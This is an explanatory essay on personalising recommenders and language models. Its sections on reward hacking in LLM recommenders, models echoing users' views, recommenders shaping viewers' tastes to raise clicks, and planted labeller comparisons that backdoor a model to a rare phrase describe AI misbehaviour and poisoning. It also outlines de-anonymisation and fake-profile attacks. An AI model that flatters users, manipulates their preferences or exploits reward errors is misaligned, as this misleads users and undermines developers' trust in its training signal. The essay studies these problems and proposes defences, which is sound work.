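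All three models inferred demographic traits from the stereotyped topics, especially gender and race. For several groups, the inference persisted even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. In one example, the model treated a man who asked about clothing design as a woman. Such errors can affect the quality of answers as well as their tone. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model gave longer and more detailed responses to users it assumed to be men than to women.

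The researchers used the probes to steer the models' internal activations towards the identity the user had stated, which effectively countered the stereotypes. The method requires access to the model's internals and a stated identity, and it doesn't help someone who would rather the model assumed nothing.

Speech models can also guess things about users from their voices. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) compared how well speech models adapted their answers to a person's age with and without hearing the person's voice. Hearing the voice shifted answers towards those suited to a child. Accuracy rose by an average of 61 percentage points for child speakers and fell by 47 points for adults. A test with only child speakers would therefore have made the models look much better at recognising age than they were.

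Balancing the training data between groups doesn't reliably close the gaps between them. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, tested this on a language model that recommended films. Balancing by age narrowed some gaps between age groups with little loss of accuracy, but balancing by gender reduced accuracy without improving any of the gender measures. Developers therefore need to measure the effect for each group, and let a person's own choices override guesses from their background as soon as possible.

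### Training a language model on the guess

A developer can use predicted preferences as a reward for training a language model. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training this way can make recommendations less personal, even when the predictions are personal.

In one study, researchers trained a small language model on Amazon customers' histories to name the next product each customer would choose. A collaborative filtering model then scored the language model's suggestions for each customer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring suggestions more likely. When the collaborative filtering model ranked beauty products directly for 15,750 customers, it put 3,407 different products first. After reinforcement learning, the language model put only 837 different products first, down from 1,317 before.

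To find out why, the researchers split each score into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is product i's average score across a sample of customer histories, and ε(u, i) is how much customer u's score differs from that average. Separate language models were then trained on each part. In the table, the hit rate is the share of customers whose next product was among the model's top ten.

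| Reward used in training | Beauty, different products ranked first | Beauty, hit rate | Sports, different products ranked first | Sports, hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Product's average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Centred score | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| Centred and rescaled score | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

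Training on the averages alone led the model to recommend the same few products to nearly everyone, probably because the average rewards the same products for every customer, so its effects add up during training. To benefit from the individual part, the model has to learn which products suit which customers' histories. The experiment shows that the averages contribute to the narrowing, but not how much of it they cause.

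Centring subtracts m(i) from each score, leaving only the individual part. Rescaling then divides this by the standard deviation of the product's scores, with a minimum divisor so that products with nearly constant scores don't receive extreme rewards. On sports products, the two steps together raised the number of different products ranked first from 169 to 1,652, a 9.8-fold increase that is the paper's headline result. The largest increase from centring alone was 4.1-fold.

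Both figures are relative to the model trained on the full score. Compared with the starting model, rescaling almost doubled the number on sports products, while centring alone lowered it. In another version, where each product had its own single token, training on the full score cut the number from 463 to 168, and the best correction brought it back only to 366.

The correction also changes the training objective. Suppose a shampoo has an average score of 8 and a soap has an average of 3, and Maya's predicted scores are 7.5 and 5. Centring subtracts each product's average, which leaves −0.5 for the shampoo and 2 for the soap, so training favours the soap even though Maya's predicted score for the shampoo is higher. In practice, the corrections had little effect on hit rates, but rescaling substantially improved recommendations for customers whose next product was moderately popular.

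Centring would be riskier for chatbots than for beauty products. For beauty products, the shared part of a score mostly reflects what sells to everyone. For chatbot responses, it also includes qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy and safety, so subtracting it would remove the reward for them. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that a single reward model learns to prefer safe behaviour if all users prefer it. But when most users favoured one goal and supplied ten times as much data as the others, the model also gave too much reward to that goal.

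Cai and colleagues warn that a language model can more easily exploit errors in a personalised reward model, because the reward model learns from little feedback.

### Identifying people from their preferences

Preference records can identify people even without their names. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed this using the ratings Netflix published for its prize contest. The paper disproved Netflix's assurances to participants that the ratings contained no private customer information and that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

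"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" describes a method that compares what an attacker knows about someone with every record in a dataset of film ratings published by Netflix. The method gives more weight to matches on rarely rated films and accepts the best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second best. An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could identify 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to identify 68%. By comparing the data with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, the researchers found the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

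A simplified calculation shows why so few ratings are enough to identify someone. Suppose a stranger's record has a 20% chance of matching each of the target's ratings, and matches are independent. The expected number of strangers who match all m ratings is 480,189 × 0.2^m, which is less than 0.01 for 11 ratings. Rare films make identification even easier, so people with unusual tastes are often the easiest to identify as well as the hardest to find neighbours for.

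Altering the ratings offers limited protection. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that changes large enough to hide people's identities would make the data useless for collaborative filtering. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit and concerns from the US Federal Trade Commission.

Publishing only the recommendations can still reveal private choices. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011), in *You Might Also Like*, studied lists like those that show shoppers what else a product's buyers bought. Suppose an attacker knows several unusual books that someone owns. If the same new title rises on the public lists for all of those books in the same week, that person has probably just bought it. The researchers used public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Hunch, according to their Princeton CITP summary, also titled *You Might Also Like*. A service can make this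 inference harder by updating its lists less often and leaving out items with few buyers.

Language models can reveal personal information in more ways. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reviews research in which language models inferred people's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in their writing. It also describes attacks that used only queries to recover private information from an AI agent's memory.

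The way a developer personalises a model also affects the risk. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. The attack detected 82.6% of the training texts when the researchers had retrained all the parameters of GPT-2, an older language model, and 1.5% when they had trained only a small set of added parameters. This is a reason to avoid fully retraining a model on one person's conversations, though even a short list of preference weights is a profile of that person.

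### False profiles and planted comparisons

Anyone who can open accounts can try to become other people's neighbour. In the earlier film example, Maya had rated Die Hard 4 and Forrest Gump 3, and the neighbour method predicted 4.7 for The Matrix and 3.0 for Wall-E. Suppose that someone wants to promote Wall-E and creates a false user who rates Die Hard 4, Forrest Gump 2, Titanic 1 and Wall-E 5. This user has a perfect correlation with Maya, and a similarity of 0.5 after shrinking. With Diane and John still among her neighbours, Maya's prediction for Wall-E becomes

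3.5 + (0.33 × (−0.5) + 0.50 × 2) / (0.33 + 0.50) = 4.5

A second identical user raises it to 4.9, and Wall-E becomes her top recommendation. Shrinkage gives little protection, because fake users can rate as many popular films as they need to resemble real people. The method is most vulnerable when a newcomer has few genuine neighbours or few people have rated the promoted item.

False profiles can also expose private data. If an attacker gives several accounts the same unusual ratings as the target, the target may be their only real neighbour. If the service then recommends an item that none of those accounts has rated, the item probably comes from the target's record.

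Preference data for language models can be manipulated in the same way. Someone could join as a labeller and answer most questions normally, but consistently choose responses that praise a certain product. Planted comparisons could also train a model to produce an unwanted behaviour when a prompt contains a rare phrase. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because they rarely include the phrase.

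The pooling method affects how much damage a false labeller can do. With Off-C²PL, a neighbour with thousands of planted comparisons could dominate a newcomer's estimate, although neighbours must have similar preferences to the newcomer, which limits how far they can pull the estimate in directions the comparisons cover well. With LoRe, one very active account can't dominate the training, but an attacker with many accounts can.

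Services can make false accounts harder to use by counting only verified purchases or checking labellers' identities. They can also look for groups of accounts with nearly identical records, limit the influence of new accounts and test whether removing a few people's data changes a prediction drastically. Filtering out everyone with unusual answers would also remove honest people with minority views, so it is safer to look for coordinated behaviour, such as many accounts promoting the same item within a few days.

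### Preferences that a system should not simply serve

Even a perfect estimate of a user's preferences can lead to a bad answer. Suppose Omar's reward increases by 1 when a chatbot agrees with him and by 0.5 when it is correct. If he is wrong about something, the BTL model gives him a 62% chance of preferring the answer that agrees with him to the correct one. More comparisons would give the reward model stronger evidence for favoring agreement. Pooling his data with that of similar users could strengthen the effect, because people who share his mistaken belief are likely to prefer the same answers.

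In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out that language models already tend to echo the views in a user's prompt. They warn that personalisation could reinforce this tendency and narrow the range of information a person sees. They do not claim that a personalised model gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

Personalisation can also reduce safety even when nobody has asked for anything unsafe. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it to individual users' choices. Its scores on a standard benchmark for these abilities fell by up to 20%. The scores fell after fine-tuning on each of two datasets of simulated users, including one where the users differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted. The scores hardly changed after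 fine-tuning on human judgements of Reddit summaries, where the labellers mostly agreed.

The benchmark measured how well the reward models judged answers, not whether a chatbot became dangerous. Some of the loss may have come from training on a narrow set of examples rather than from personalisation itself. Even so, developers should repeat their safety tests after adapting a model to a user, because the original results may no longer apply.

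A system can also change the preferences it predicts. Suppose a viewer clicks on half of the documentaries and half of the celebrity news recommended to them. Each week of celebrity news raises their click rate for it by half a percentage point, while documentaries have no effect. A system that maximises clicks over a year will recommend only celebrity news, and the click rate will reach 76% by the end of the year. The viewer's record will then show a strong preference that the recommendations helped create.

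An accuracy test would count this as a success because the viewer has become easier to predict. Kirk and colleagues cite research on recommenders that found people's tastes becoming more uniform over time. To measure such changes, a service could give a randomly chosen group of users recommendations that aren't personalised, and compare how their tastes and those of other users change over several months. A change in taste isn't always harmful, since someone might learn to enjoy opera through good recommendations, so the service could also ask people whether they are happy with how their viewing has changed.

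### What to personalise and what to keep the same

Kirk and colleagues note that language models' shared behaviour often reflects feedback from fewer than 100 labellers, who follow guidelines written by a few developers. Adapting a model to each user could serve people whom those labellers don't represent, including those who speak less common dialects or have different cultural expectations. It also gives users more control over a tool they rely on.

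The argument for a common standard is that a person's preferred answer can harm them or someone else. Outsiders can also test and discuss a common standard more easily than a separate policy for each user. Personalisation may require more effort from minorities, because the default suits them least.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. The law prohibits some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within those limits, each company decides what else its models won't do, and companies may differ on matters such as political satire. Users can change whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

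There are two main ways to build such limits into a reward. One adds a weighted safety score, shared by all users, to the personal reward. Suppose an unsafe answer has a personal reward of 3 and a safety score of 0, while a safe answer scores 1 on both. The safe answer wins only if the safety score's weight is more than 2. For a user whose preferences are twice as strong, the weight must be more than 4. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* also identifies the need to tune this weight carefully as a serious problem.

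The other approach rejects every answer below a minimum safety score, then uses the personal reward to choose among the rest, so a strong preference can't override the safety limit. Cai and colleagues suggest a shared safety model of this kind. The same design could reject answers with factual errors, leaving length, tone and level of detail to the user.

But a shared filter can bring back the problems of the majority standard. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' judgements of harmful content with those of different groups of people. On three of the four datasets used to profile the models, the models' judgements agreed least with those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the pattern varied between models.

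*Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) adapts a model's sensitivity to toxic language to each user. In its results, the best method differed between racial groups, but the groups were of unequal size and the measurements relied on automatic toxicity scores.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) offers a compromise for such disputed cases. It uses LoRe or a similar method to learn a reward model for each potential juror, filters these models democratically and forms a jury from them. The jury can change over time, but its decision applies to everyone. The method still depends on accurate predictions for jurors with unusual views, whose choices are the hardest to predict.

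For now, the safest policy is to personalise style, keep safety and truthfulness the same for everyone, and settle disputed limits through a public process. Developers probably lose little by doing this, because adapting to real labellers has usually produced only small gains.

### Legal limits

European Union law already gives some users a way to avoid inferred preferences. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation's definition of profiling includes automated predictions of a person's preferences or interests from their data, so it covers collaborative filtering for identifiable users. A version without profiling might show the newest or most popular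 items.

The rule covers platforms that publish their users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces. It generally doesn't cover a streaming service with its own licensed catalogue or a chatbot that only answers users privately, although a chatbot with web search may count as a search engine. Article 27 of the same act requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them.

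The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these restrictions also cover data from which someone could infer such facts. Film ratings that reveal a person's politics could therefore count as sensitive, even if the service never asked about politics.

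Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It has also prohibited exploiting vulnerabilities related to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. These prohibitions could cover a chatbot that exploits a lonely user's inferred weaknesses, but ordinary flattery would probably not meet the standard of significant harm.

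The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to regularly assess systemic risks from their recommender systems, including discrimination and other effects on fundamental rights. It does not specify how accurate recommendations must be for people with unusual tastes, so platforms must choose which groups to compare and how large a gap in accuracy requires action.
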